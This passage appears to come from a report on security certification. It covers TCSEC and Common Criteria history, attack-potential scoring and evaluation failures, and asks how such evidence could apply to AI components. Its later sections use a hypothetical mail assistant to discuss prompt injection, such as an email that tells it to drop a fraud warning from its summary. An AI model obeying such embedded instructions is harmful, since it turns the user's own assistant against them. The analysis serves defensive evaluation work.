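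EAL6 and EAL7 resemble the TCSEC's class A1. Both levels require a formal policy model with a proof, and EAL7 also requires proofs connecting the formal descriptions of the interfaces and the high-level design. As in A1, the proofs do not extend to the source code. ENISA's *Formal methods* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, notes that the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria requires the model to cover all the security functionality in the security target, unless the evaluation is a multi-assurance one. The previous version let developers choose which policies to model. The stricter rule prevents them from leaving claimed functions out of the model, but it also gives vendors at these levels a reason to claim fewer functions.

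### Three different things called certification levels

The Common Criteria use ranked levels as well as protection profiles, but the levels rank only assurance. A TCSEC class combined required functions with required evidence, so a B1 system always had labels and mandatory access control. An EAL4 product could be a firewall, a database or a smart card, because the rating shows only how much evidence supports the product's security claims. A buyer has to look up those claims in the security target.

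A profile that requires exact conformance fixes both the functions and the evidence, as a TCSEC class did. But it covers only one kind of product, such as routers, and has no rank, so a product either passes or fails. The US scheme later turned to profiles of this kind in place of EALs.

The flat approach gets its rigour from prescribed tests. Two of the assurance components behind the network device tests, ADV_FSP.1 and ATE_IND.1, are the ones EAL1 uses, so the profile would sit near the bottom of the graded scale. Yet its tests are far more specific than anything in the generic EAL1 package. A buyer would not necessarily learn more about certificate handling from an EAL3 evaluation with broader evidence but no prescribed tests.

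So anyone who proposes to "certify AI in levels" has to specify what, if anything, the scheme would rank. It could rank bundles of functions and evidence, rank evidence alone, or just set a pass mark for each of several unranked profiles.

### Scoring an attack

Each EAL's last column rests on a calculation. When evaluators find a possible vulnerability, they estimate how much effort an attacker would need to discover and exploit it. They score five factors and add up the points:

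$$S = \text{time} + \text{expertise} + \text{knowledge} + \text{opportunity} + \text{equipment}$$

These are the values in version 3.1 of the methodology, from 2017:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three months 10; four months 13; five months 15; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
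| Knowledge of the product | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

"Restricted" knowledge is what a vendor shares under a confidentiality agreement, while "critical" knowledge is known to only a few individuals. The window of opportunity is how long the attacker needs access to the product, or how many copies the attacker needs. If there is no window, the attack doesn't count.

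A total below 25 falls into one of four bands, named after the attacker who could carry out the attack: basic (0 to 9), enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19) or high (20 to 24). At 25 or more, the attack is beyond a high-potential attacker, and the product may keep the vulnerability at any evaluation level.

Take a router that fails to check whether the signer of a certificate was entitled to sign. Suppose an expert (6) finds this in three weeks (4) by studying software that anyone can download (0). To use the flaw, the attacker has to sit on the network path for a few hours (1) with an ordinary laptop (0):

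$$S = 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11$$

Exploiting this flaw requires an attacker with enhanced-basic attack potential. At EAL2 or EAL3, the router only has to resist basic attackers, so the flaw would not make it fail. It would fail at EAL4, which requires resistance to enhanced-basic attackers.

A single judgement can also change the verdict. If the evaluator decides that a proficient person could have found the flaw, expertise drops from 6 to 3 and the total to 8, which is basic, and the router fails at EAL2 as well. If somebody published a tool for the attack, a proficient attacker could finish in an afternoon, and the score would fall to 0 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4 even though the router's code had not changed. The points are a convention for making expert judgements comparable and do not measure the probability of attack.

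### What the 2026 editions changed

ISO and IEC published new editions of all five parts of ISO/IEC 15408, and of the methodology in ISO/IEC 18045, in spring 2026. The big changes came in 2022, when ISO and IEC added exact conformance, direct rationale, multi-assurance evaluation and Part 4 to the standard.

Part 1 now has more accurate rules for modules that build on several bases. In Part 2, the catalogue of functional requirements, the editors restructured the text, reviewed the dependencies between components and added notes on the four operations. Part 3 gained a developer action that had been missing from the requirement for a formal policy model (ISO/IEC, 2026). The changes to Part 4 were only typographical and editorial. Laboratories will probably notice the changes to the methodology most, because ISO/IEC reviewed and updated the work units for every component.

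Certification schemes work from their own published version of the text, which in March 2026 was still CC:2022. Common Criteria's *Publications* makes the latest corrections to it mandatory. These are in CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), which is 263 pages long. Until the end of 2027, vendors may also base a CC:2022 security target on a profile from the older version 3.1, so evaluators will work with a mixture of versions for a while.

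None of the main changes in the 2026 editions concerns AI, but the working group responsible for the standards has begun to look at it. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026), the group is drafting a separate attack potential table for image recognition by deep learning. It is also studying whether the target of evaluation, a concept designed for products on the customer's premises, still fits cloud services and AI. In March 2026 the group extended that study by six months, and the study's findings could affect the next revision.

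## How well did the two schemes serve ordinary software?

The Computer Security Center expected vendors to earn a C2 rating and then climb, and very few climbed. Lipner tabulates the TCSEC evaluations that vendors completed between 1984 and 1998. His yearly figures add up as follows, counting a product again each time a new version went through:

| Class | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| C1 | 1 |
| C2 | 32 |
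| B1 | 28 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B3 | 5 |
| A1 | 4 |
| Total | 76 |

Four in five TCSEC evaluations ended at C2 or B1. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, both from Honeywell, had reached B2 or above. Multics was rated B2, and SCOMP, a secure minicomputer system, was rated A1. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system for the PC, then gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to market it. Digital Equipment Corporation aimed its VAX security kernel at A1 but cancelled the evaluation in 1990 because too few customers wanted the product. By Lipner's account, nobody started another system aimed at B2 or higher after that. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, charted evaluations under all the national schemes up to 2006 and found that few products had ever changed their assurance level.

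Government buyers did not use the ratings as the designers had hoped. Schaefer recalls a procurement officer who refused to let the Air Force ask for a B2 system, arguing that the requirement was anticompetitive because only Multics had the rating. Other buyers demanded A1 when B1 would have been enough, and one asked for A2, a class that did not exist. Schaefer could not even persuade the Center's director or most of its office chiefs to use the products it had rated.

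A mandate to buy evaluated systems worked better, but only for the lower classes. In 1987 a government committee told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Vendors completed 17 evaluations in 1994, after never completing more than six in a year.

### What an evaluation cost

Smith reports in *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations* that one vendor informally put the cost of a mid-1990s B1 evaluation at $2.5 million. The usual estimate for a roughly comparable EAL4 evaluation was $1 million. The B1 figure is weak evidence because it comes from a single vendor's recollection.

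The figures for A1 are better because Smith worked on LOCK, a government-funded system meant to meet every A1 requirement and exceed some. Its TCB took 211,000 hours of labour, or about 105 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. The team completed its proofs, passed its tests and shipped a product, the Standard Mail Guard, which passed email between classified and less classified networks. But LOCK never finished the evaluation. The software was hard to move to newer hardware, and the National Security Agency (NSA) did not want to repeat the work with a more portable version.

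LOCK also gives some idea of what the formal work achieved. In a 90-day study of the mail guard, the testers found far more flaws than the assurance team did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the count included every kind of flaw, while the proofs concerned only the separation of classification levels. Smith reasonably concludes that formal assurance finds the flaws it is designed to find, and that practical systems have many important properties nobody can specify formally.

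Delay may have hurt vendors more than cost did. The Center evaluated products free of charge, but its evaluators treated each ruling on what the criteria meant as a precedent. Schaefer writes that a ruling could take weeks, months or years, and that rulings always seemed to add requirements, a pattern people called "criteria creep". Meanwhile, vendors could not get firm advice on their designs. Some cancelled products because the hardware had become obsolete before the evaluation ended. Vendors that completed an evaluation often held a rating for a version several maintenance releases older than the one on sale.

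The TCSEC required little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on more, according to Lipner. Vendors hired people to write this documentation for the evaluators, and their developers did not work from it.

The first public draft of the TCSEC named RACF, IBM's access control add-on for mainframes, as an example of C2. But in 1984 RACF received only a C1, and no other product ever received that rating. Two insiders each attribute the lower rating to a single shortcoming, but they remember different ones. Lipner recalls that RACF did not clear leftover data from reused storage, because IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the system too much. Schaefer recalls that customers could switch off auditing.

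### No credit outside the class

The National Research Council committee accepted in its 1991 report that there were good arguments for bundling functions and evidence into a few classes. Evaluators work faster once they have seen many products of the same class. Vendors can aim at a few targets and spread the cost over more customers. Buyers who know little about security are less likely to order a senseless combination, such as elaborate access controls with no audit log.

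The committee's main objection was that a vendor got no credit for anything outside the bundle. Its example was the Clark-Wilson model, a 1987 account of how businesses protect the integrity of their records. A system built for that model would suit an ordinary company well but might not qualify for any class. A system that did qualify would get the same rating with or without the Clark-Wilson functions. LOCK had the same problem at the top of the scale, since no rating existed for what it offered beyond A1. The same report's appendix on the TCSEC, *The Orange Book* (National Research Council, 1991), extends the complaint to products that met the purpose of a requirement but not its literal wording.

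The TCSEC classes fitted networks and databases badly. The Center published "interpretations" that applied the TCSEC to each. Schaefer and several colleagues had argued against publishing them because people knew much less about building secure networks and databases than about building secure operating systems. The committee found that the network interpretation's product criteria had little direct application to real networks, which seldom consist of one uniform product. It also thought the interpretation's rules for combining rated products had not been very useful.

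The underlying access rules were also a problem. Lipner cites a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with military email, in which a system based on the Bell-LaPadula model was almost unusable when people handled messages at several classification levels. Most commercial customers didn't want mandatory access control.

The committee thought the classes misled inexperienced buyers into believing they could solve a complex security problem by picking a rating. It recommended somewhat less bundled criteria, with guidelines to help these buyers choose.

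### The case for the TCSEC

Its defenders reply that the scheme produced the most rigorous commercial systems of its time and that nothing sold since has matched them. A generation later, Schaefer found essentially no commercial system in use with protection equal to that of B2 Multics or GEMSOS, another A1-rated system. The products that replaced them had millions of lines of highly privileged code and needed constant security patches.

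At a 2013 conference, Roger Schell, who had originally argued for the ranked classes, said that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch. He and some NSA veterans cited a Multics system that had run for 20 years without one. Smith, who was on the same panel, replied that he had used Multics systems whose operators did fix them over time, and that nobody had shown that the unpatched system stayed secure. A flawed system can go unpatched if nobody with the skill to attack it ever gets the chance. Schell also thought that the LOCK team must have carried out the A1 process incorrectly, since its statistics differed from what he had seen elsewhere, but he had no documents to support this.

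A more modest defence of the TCSEC is that it spread knowledge of security. A veteran of the period argues this in a comment on Faigin's *Musings on a Book of Orange* (2013), a blog post by a security evaluator, though he or she calls the scheme a failure as a source of products. Engineers who had learned about security from the evaluation teams took that knowledge with them from company to company. Faigin credits "C2 by '92" with some of the security in Windows NT, from which later versions of Windows descend. Lipner accepts that most major operating systems acquired the C2 functions, but he asks whether vendors would have added them anyway, and he thinks that on the whole the scheme did more harm than good.

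### More certificates, and a new paymaster

The Common Criteria attracted far more products than the TCSEC, which had typically produced about five evaluations a year. Smith found 200 to 300 a year under the Common Criteria from 2007 onwards, for products ranging from smart cards to devices that record the mileage of lorries. Vendors no longer had to add functions they didn't need, and private laboratories could take on more work than one government office.

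Most security products never went through an evaluation. Smith compared the lists of certified products with reviews in security magazines from 2003 and 2004, and estimated that 3% to 6% of the reviewed products had certificates. The share was closer to 20% for firewalls. Many vendors tried evaluation once and gave it up.

The use of private laboratories also changed who paid for evaluations. In *Certification and evaluation* (2009), Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria described certification as a market in which one side knows much more than the other. The vendor chooses the laboratory and pays its fee. Buyers cannot tell a thorough evaluation from a lax one, because both end in the same certificate, so they have no reason to pay more for a thorough one. A strict laboratory takes the vendor's time and money without bringing in extra sales. Laboratories therefore have an incentive to be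 lenient, and the main check on them is the national authority that reviews their reports.

There is some evidence that vendors shop around. In late 1999, American laboratories' first estimates for Common Criteria evaluations were two to three times as high as British ones, and Smith concluded that vendors look for the cheapest criteria and laboratories. After 1996, fewer than a quarter of all evaluations took place in the United States, although American companies dominated the industry. These figures show that vendors respond to price, but they don't show that cheaper or easier evaluations are less thorough, which Anderson and Fuloria's argument also requires.

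The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the US Common Criteria programme for offering no metrics or evidence that it made products more secure, according to FCW's *GAO* (2006). The same audit found that an EAL4 evaluation took 9 to 25 months and cost $150,000 to $350,000, so agencies often found only old versions on the list of evaluated products. "We're just going through the motions," Symantec's head of product certification told the trade magazine GCN (2007).

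### Certified and broken

Researchers have since found serious flaws in certified products. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Steven Murdoch, Mike Bond and Ross Anderson, 2012) discusses one of the simplest, in a certified PIN-entry device, the keypad terminal on which shoppers type the code for a bank card. An attacker could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto an internal communication line. The certification report was withheld from the people who had to rely on the device.

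ROCA, a flaw that researchers published in 2017, affected chips with high assurance ratings. The chips' software generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern that let an attacker calculate a private key from the matching public key. Two later attacks, TPM-Fail and Minerva, recovered signing keys from small differences in how long devices took to compute signatures.

These cases point to more than one weakness. The paperclip attack needed no rare skill or equipment, so a curious evaluator might well have thought of it. Finding ROCA took sophisticated cryptanalysis, and a more conscientious laboratory could easily have missed it too, but the evaluations that missed it had claimed resistance to attackers with high attack potential. A handful of famous cases cannot show whether certified products are better or worse than uncertified ones.

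### Why the United States dropped the assurance levels

For its first few years the Common Criteria worked much as the TCSEC had, with extensive design documents and frequent rulings on interpretation. Then, in the late 1990s, an industry grew up around finding vulnerabilities. According to Lipner, its work showed that evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. In about 2005 some national schemes began to doubt the process, and the members eventually concluded that examining design documents in detail brought no benefit.

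Faigin's plausible explanation is that vendors never made design assurance part of their normal practice, so they wrote the documents after they had built the product. A higher EAL then meant more documents written after the fact. A design description can improve a product if engineers have to work from it, but one that a consultant writes afterwards is useful only to the evaluator.

The US scheme replaced EALs with protection profiles that require exact conformance. Every product of one kind now faces the same requirements and tests, which makes results comparable, but the scheme no longer grades products by depth of evaluation. In 2014 it also announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, the main focus of the TCSEC, did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would test only specific features.

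Under the 2014 international agreement, countries recognise one another's certificates only up to EAL2, unless the product meets a collaborative protection profile written by an international technical community, such as the network device profile. A country that accepts a foreign certificate relies on work that its own experts have not checked. This is easier to accept when the profile prescribes the tests than when the result depends on how well a foreign evaluator understood a complicated design.

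The same difficulty had come up in 1991, when staff at the NSA and its evaluation centre told the National Research Council committee that mutual recognition might be feasible up to about B1 but not above. The committee attributed this limit partly to the subjectivity of evaluation and perhaps also to reluctance to trust outsiders with systems that protect classified data. Vendors also might not want to show foreign evaluators the details of their designs.

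### Nine ways for an evaluation to go wrong

Most criticism of the Common Criteria comes from people who study certificates from the outside. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, writes as a former evaluator at an accredited US laboratory and sorts the failures that recur across vendors into nine classes:

| Class | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| E1. Scope of the security target | The boundary takes in too much, leaves out too much, or hands important functions to the environment |
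| E2. Conformance to the profile | The product lacks something the profile demands, such as local storage for audit logs |
| E3. Coverage of requirements | The security target claims twelve sets of encryption methods and the device offers nine |
| E4. Assurance evidence | A document explains what the product is for instead of what its interfaces do |
| E5. Cryptography | The vendor cannot document the source of randomness inside another company's chip |
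| E6. Functional tests | Testers cover what they can easily reach, and nobody tests combinations of features |
| E7. Vulnerability analysis | Buyers take a limited search for an unlimited one |
| E8. Guidance | The manual does not lead to the certified configuration, or a reboot undoes it |
| E9. Drift after certification | The product and its settings change while the certificate stays the same |

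Patel traces seven of the nine to vendors' decisions, often made years before the evaluation. He attributes E7 and E9 to the scheme itself. He also lists components that learn from data as one of the scheme's open problems.

**The evaluated boundary can leave out what buyers rely on (E1).** Suppose a company sells a remote access gateway that customers mostly use through a web portal. The vendor draws the boundary around the part that encrypts network traffic and leaves the portal outside. It also states that the customer's own directory server will check passwords, so the laboratory assumes that the login works and doesn't test it. The product can then pass without any dishonesty by the vendor, and the certificate would still be accurate if an attacker broke into the portal that customers bought the gateway to use.

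Each exclusion may be reasonable, since the vendor doesn't control the customer's directory server. Patel argues that enough of them leave the evaluation with little substance. He blames pressure from marketing departments, which want to certify as much as possible, and from consultants, who look for the smallest claim a laboratory can evaluate. Boundaries also move during evaluations. The published security target for Red Hat's JBoss application server records that the vendor removed requirements in one revision and added components in a later one. This is evidence of trouble over scope, but it doesn't show that any buyer was misled.

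Exact conformance stops the vendor from dropping a requirement that is in the profile, but a popular feature outside the profile still goes unexamined.

In an evaluation against a US-style protection profile, the evaluator searches public sources for known flaws that might affect the product, forms hypotheses from them and tests those. The product has to withstand only an attacker with basic attack potential. A buyer who hears that it has passed vulnerability analysis and penetration testing may overestimate this work and imagine skilled attackers spending weeks on the product.

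The search also misses flaws published after it ends. Evaluators search by name, so if the vendor hasn't told the laboratory that a device contains an outdated encryption library, the evaluator won't know to look up that library's flaws. The methodology can require evaluators to search and test, but it can't require them to find an unknown flaw. How far they go beyond the minimum depends on their skill, their curiosity and the time left on the contract.

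Patel still thinks the search is worth doing, because it reliably catches known flaws in inherited components if the vendor lists those components honestly. He advises vendors who face stronger attackers to buy deeper testing separately. But buyers cannot tell from the certificate how thorough the search was.

Patel acknowledges the limits of his evidence. His experience comes from one laboratory under one national scheme between 2019 and 2021, and because of client confidentiality, all his named examples come from public documents. Vulnerability analysis is the class furthest from his own work, so his account of E7 relies mainly on the standard and other people's research. He makes no claim about how often any of the nine failures occurs, and instead points to work such as *sec-certs* (2024), in which Adam Janovský and colleagues matched disclosed vulnerabilities to certified products across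 the public record.

### Separating design from incentives

The TCSEC programme originally paid for evaluation differently from the Common Criteria, which helps to separate faults in the schemes' design from faults in their incentives. At first the Center carried out every TCSEC evaluation itself, so no vendor could pick a lenient evaluator. It adopted commercial laboratories only later, as Smith notes. The Center's early evaluations were strict but slow, because the TCSEC's text was vague and evaluators lost nothing by asking for more. Changing who paid for evaluation would not by itself have made the text clearer.

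The TCSEC's refusal to credit anything outside a class was purely a matter of design. KVM/370, RACF and LOCK would have faced it however evaluation was paid for. The shortage of A1 systems is mostly evidence about demand. Digital cancelled its kernel because customers did not want it, so the cancellation does not show whether A1 required good evidence. The 211,000 hours that LOCK took are better evidence about the design, although a larger market could have spread those hours over many more copies.

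The design and incentives of the Common Criteria are harder to separate. The standard lets vendors draw a narrow boundary around what is evaluated, and they have a commercial incentive to do so. Paying laboratories from a public fund would weaken their motive to overlook an attack like the paperclip one, but it would not have given evaluators the mathematics behind ROCA.

The payment problem also matters more for some parts of an evaluation than for others. Every laboratory must run the network device profile's certificate log tests the same way, so a vendor gains little there by choosing a lenient laboratory. It could gain a great deal in the vulnerability search, where the laboratory decides how hard to look.

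## Which links in the chain of evidence break for a learned component?

Changing how laboratories are paid cannot produce missing evidence. An A1 vendor had to link a written policy to a specification and the specification to the code, and show that customers received the product the evaluators had tested. One of these links survives almost unchanged when the component is learned, and for some small networks researchers can supply a stronger link than A1 required. Nearly all the links are hard to establish for Property 2 of the mail assistant, which is that it never obeys instructions contained in an incoming message.

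### Can anyone write the policy down?

Suppose a supplier writes, "Please resend the March invoice to our new accounts address." If the user has asked for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant should only report the request. If the user has said "deal with whatever the suppliers need", the user may want the invoice resent. A fraudster could also send the same sentence, so nobody can tell from the message alone whether acting on it breaks Property 2. Grammar doesn't settle this either, because an assistant can also act on a plain statement, for example by changing the calendar after reading "The meeting has moved to Room 4".

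According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a claim of dependability has to be explicit to be useful. A vendor could make Property 2 explicit by narrowing it to a claim such as "the assistant sends no mail unless the user has asked it to send mail", which an evaluator could check. But the narrow version is precise because it leaves out most of what the buyer was worried about. A hostile message could still tell the assistant to leave a fraud warning out of its summary, and the assistant would comply without sending any mail.

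### What would a specification of a language model be?

A top-level specification describes what a system does at its interface. A language model's interface is easy to describe, since the model takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word. Stating which probabilities should follow which text is much harder. The only complete account of that is the parameters themselves and the arithmetic that uses them. If a vendor submitted those as the specification, the model would match it by definition, so a reviewer would learn nothing from the match.

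The vendor could instead write guidelines in prose, such as "treat the text of an email as information, never as a command", but these would only restate the policy. A reviewer couldn't use them to predict what the model will do with a given email. Patel sees the same obstacle for the laboratory. The requirements in a protection profile are precise because they are lists, such as the encryption methods a device supports, which an evaluator can check one entry at a time. A learned function has no such list, and Patel finds it unclear what a requirement for a classifier should specify.

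Other learned components have good specifications, though usually partial ones. ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks, advises aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs describing the aircraft's state and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. Engineers have written ten properties for these networks, each defining which outputs are acceptable over a range of inputs. The aerospace company Collins has written similar properties for networks that predict how long a mechanical part will last. One kind requires the prediction to fall within an expected range whenever the sensor readings fall within given ranges.

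This works because the inputs are physical quantities, so the engineer can express what they mean as a range of numbers. No one knows how to define the emails that contain an instruction this way.

### Proving that a network meets its specification

A1 accepted an informal mapping from the specification to the code. For a network like ACAS Xu, a program called a verifier can provide stronger evidence by proving that the trained parameters satisfy a property for every input in a region.

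One of the simplest methods is interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network's arithmetic instead of single numbers. Take a toy filter that reads two numbers describing an email, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

The filter flags an email as containing an instruction if $y$ is above zero. For an email with $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, the neurons give 1.0 and 0.2, so $y = 0.8$ and the filter flags it. Would it still flag the email if an attacker could shift $x_1$ and $x_2$ by up to 0.1 each?

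- The inputs now lie in the ranges $x_1 \in [0.5, 0.7]$ and $x_2 \in [0.3, 0.5]$.
- The first neuron is smallest when both inputs are smallest and largest when both are largest, so $h_1 \in [0.8, 1.2]$.
- The second is smallest at $0.5 - 0.5$ and largest at $0.7 - 0.3$, so $h_2 \in [0, 0.4]$.
- The output is therefore at least $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$.

Since 0.4 is above zero, the filter flags every point in the region. The region contains infinitely many points, so no amount of testing could have established this.

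The method can also fail to prove something true. If the attacker can shift each number by 0.25, the same steps give $h_1 \ge 0.5$ and $h_2 \le 0.7$, which guarantee only that $y \ge -0.2$. The real minimum is 0.3. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest $h_1$, which needs $x_1 = 0.35$, with the highest $h_2$, which needs $x_1 = 0.85$, and no single email has both values. A verifier can fix this by splitting the region at $x_1 = 0.6$ and bounding each part separately. The lower bound on $y$ is then 0.05 in each part, so the proof succeeds.

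These errors accumulate in deeper networks. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that parts of a very small language model, BERT-tiny, would keep giving the most weight to the same word when the input shifted slightly. In the model's second layer, interval bound propagation succeeded in 3.8% of cases. Their method, which tracks how quantities depend on each other, succeeded in 92.5%, and a search for counterexamples showed that no method could have exceeded 95%.

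### How far verifiers have got

Verifiers can prove some properties of learned components, and the best evidence comes from the 2026 results of an annual competition between verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The runner-up settled 3,108, and its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

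A vendor shouldn't expect a 94% success rate on its own network, because the people who propose the competition's problems choose the networks and time limits, and they want problems that current tools can at least attempt. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the largest appeared in only 18 problems, some of which let an attacker change just one pixel. The competition also included two image classifiers built as transformers, the design behind today's language models. Each had fewer than 80,000 parameters because the proposers had reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible.

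Verifiers are software too, and they have bugs. Eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and an unfinished newcomer gave 955. In the long run, the organisers want every tool to produce proofs that a separate program can check, and a certification scheme would presumably require the same.

The usual property for image classifiers is robustness: the network's answer must stay the same however an attacker alters the image, as long as no pixel value changes by more than a set amount. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. One set of competition problems came from networks whose training was designed to make such proofs easier. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for the standard-width versions:

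| Test images | Largest change to a pixel value, on a scale of 255 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in 10 categories | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, photographs in 200 categories | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

A change of 8 in 255 is hard to notice, yet the network trained to withstand it misclassifies more than 40% of photographs even with no attacker present. Some of the gap between the two accuracy columns comes from the limits of the tools. Across six such networks, the winning verifier reached no answer within 1,000 seconds on about 5% of images.

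For security, the bigger problem is the inputs left without a proof. The induction proof for the Bell-LaPadula rules covered every possible sequence of requests, but a certified accuracy of 66% leaves about a third of the images without a proof, and an attacker who can choose the image will choose one of those.

Some proofs about networks cover more than small changes to particular examples. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of flight conditions. Another set of competition problems, on safety certificates for control systems, requires proof over every state the system can be in, though only two to six numbers describe each state. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) is part of a line of work aimed at robustness for all inputs.

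### When the input is language

Property 2 is about text, and its weak point is the link between the proof and the meaning of the text, as the competition's safeNLP problems show. Their designers wanted to prove that a small network recognises certain kinds of sentence, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human, however the user phrases it. A filter that detects instructions in emails would have a very similar task.

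The designers started with a sentence and generated variants with the same meaning, by changing characters or words, or by having a language model rephrase it. An existing language model then turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box that contained all the variants of one sentence and used verifiers to try to prove that the network classified every point in the box correctly. The network had about 4,000 parameters, which is small enough for verifiers to handle easily.

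The proof would show that a small network behaves correctly inside a box drawn around sampled rephrasings, but the buyer needs it to behave correctly on any sentence with the same meaning. A rephrasing that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and an attacker will look for one. The box may also contain points that correspond to no sentence, or to a sentence that means something else. The proof doesn't cover the larger model that turned the sentences into numbers, either.

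Zhang and colleagues worked with a larger model, GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. For 50 text samples, they tried to certify that the model's most likely next word would stay the same if the numbers representing the text shifted slightly. They succeeded for 45 samples when they compared that word with only the 19 next most likely candidates, and for 20 when they compared it with the full vocabulary of about 50,000. These results are weaker than the proofs for ACAS Xu because they depend on an error term that the researchers estimated by sampling and then doubled for safety.

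The permitted shift was also tiny, between 3% and 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the certified region around a text contains no other text that anyone could type. The result is progress in mathematics, because until recently verifiers could not handle a model of this size. But it gives a buyer of the mail assistant no protection, because changing even one word of an email takes the text outside the certified region.

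### Can interpretability replace the mapping to code?

When a verifier cannot cover the whole model, a vendor might offer a different kind of correspondence by trying to show which parts of the network do what. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) preferred to call networks "glass boxes" rather than black boxes in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, a certification proposal from the inspection company TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz. Anyone with the parameters can reproduce every operation, but the operations interact in too many ways for a person to follow the whole decision.

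Interpretability researchers try to make a model's internals readable. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to stand in for part of the model. This network has many units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. An evaluator could then look for a feature such as "about to follow a request from an email" and check when it is active.

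This only works if the active features depend on what the text means. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested stand-ins for five families of open models by rephrasing sentences and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. One test replaced a single word with a synonym and kept the most disruptive replacement. In the worst layer of GPT-2, only 8 or 9 of the 20 features remained in the top 20, by a rough conversion of the paper's overlap scores. For a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, about 15 remained. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about 2 remained for GPT-2. In one example, the features for a request about growing a dangerous microbe changed from "pathogen" culture to "workplace" culture, and an auditor relying on them would have let the request through.

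Some of this instability comes from the model rather than the stand-in, since GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-synonym changes. But Ladner and Althoff also cite research in which two stand-ins trained on the same model with the same data learned different features, so two laboratories could produce different maps of the same product.

The same paper contains the most promising result for certification, the first proved limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the part of the model it represents. Retraining the stand-in for one layer of GPT-2 with verification in mind cut that limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive rephrasing. The work covered one layer at a time because verifiers do not yet scale to a whole language model. Even a stand-in that matches the model closely may have no feature for the behaviour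 an evaluator is looking for.

Zhang and colleagues used their method to check other researchers' finding that two components of GPT-2 detect repeated names. Under very small shifts to 60 test sentences, one component provably kept its behaviour in all 60, and the other in only one. An evaluator could use a check like this to decide which interpretability claims to rely on. For now, interpretability falls well short of accounting for all the parameters and seems most useful for suggesting where testers should attack, which was also one of the uses of the A1 mapping.

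### What do clean tests show?

That leaves testing with most of the work. Suppose the evaluator sends the assistant $n$ emails containing instructions, and it obeys none of them. If each email has the same probability $p$ of causing a failure, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

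3,000 clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%. An assistant that failed at that rate and read 200 such emails a day would obey about one every five days. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, the evaluator would need three million clean trials.

Engineers have known for decades that testing scales badly as the required reliability rises. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until its first expected failure would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges that such reliability is difficult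 to demonstrate by testing.

Part of this problem does not apply to a language model. Butler and Finelli allowed that testing could work for a system that rarely receives inputs in use but can process them quickly in a laboratory. A vendor can run thousands of copies of a mail assistant at once, so testing it on three million emails is feasible. Someone still has to decide whether each response was a failure, which again raises the difficulty of defining an instruction.

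How much a failure-free test proves also depends on what the evaluator knew beforehand. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if all we know about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for as long again. In one example, an evaluator who wants to claim a typical million hours without failure after testing for 1,000 hours must already believe roughly that before the test begins. The design evidence for an A1 system could justify some such belief, but the evaluator of a learned component has very little to base one on.

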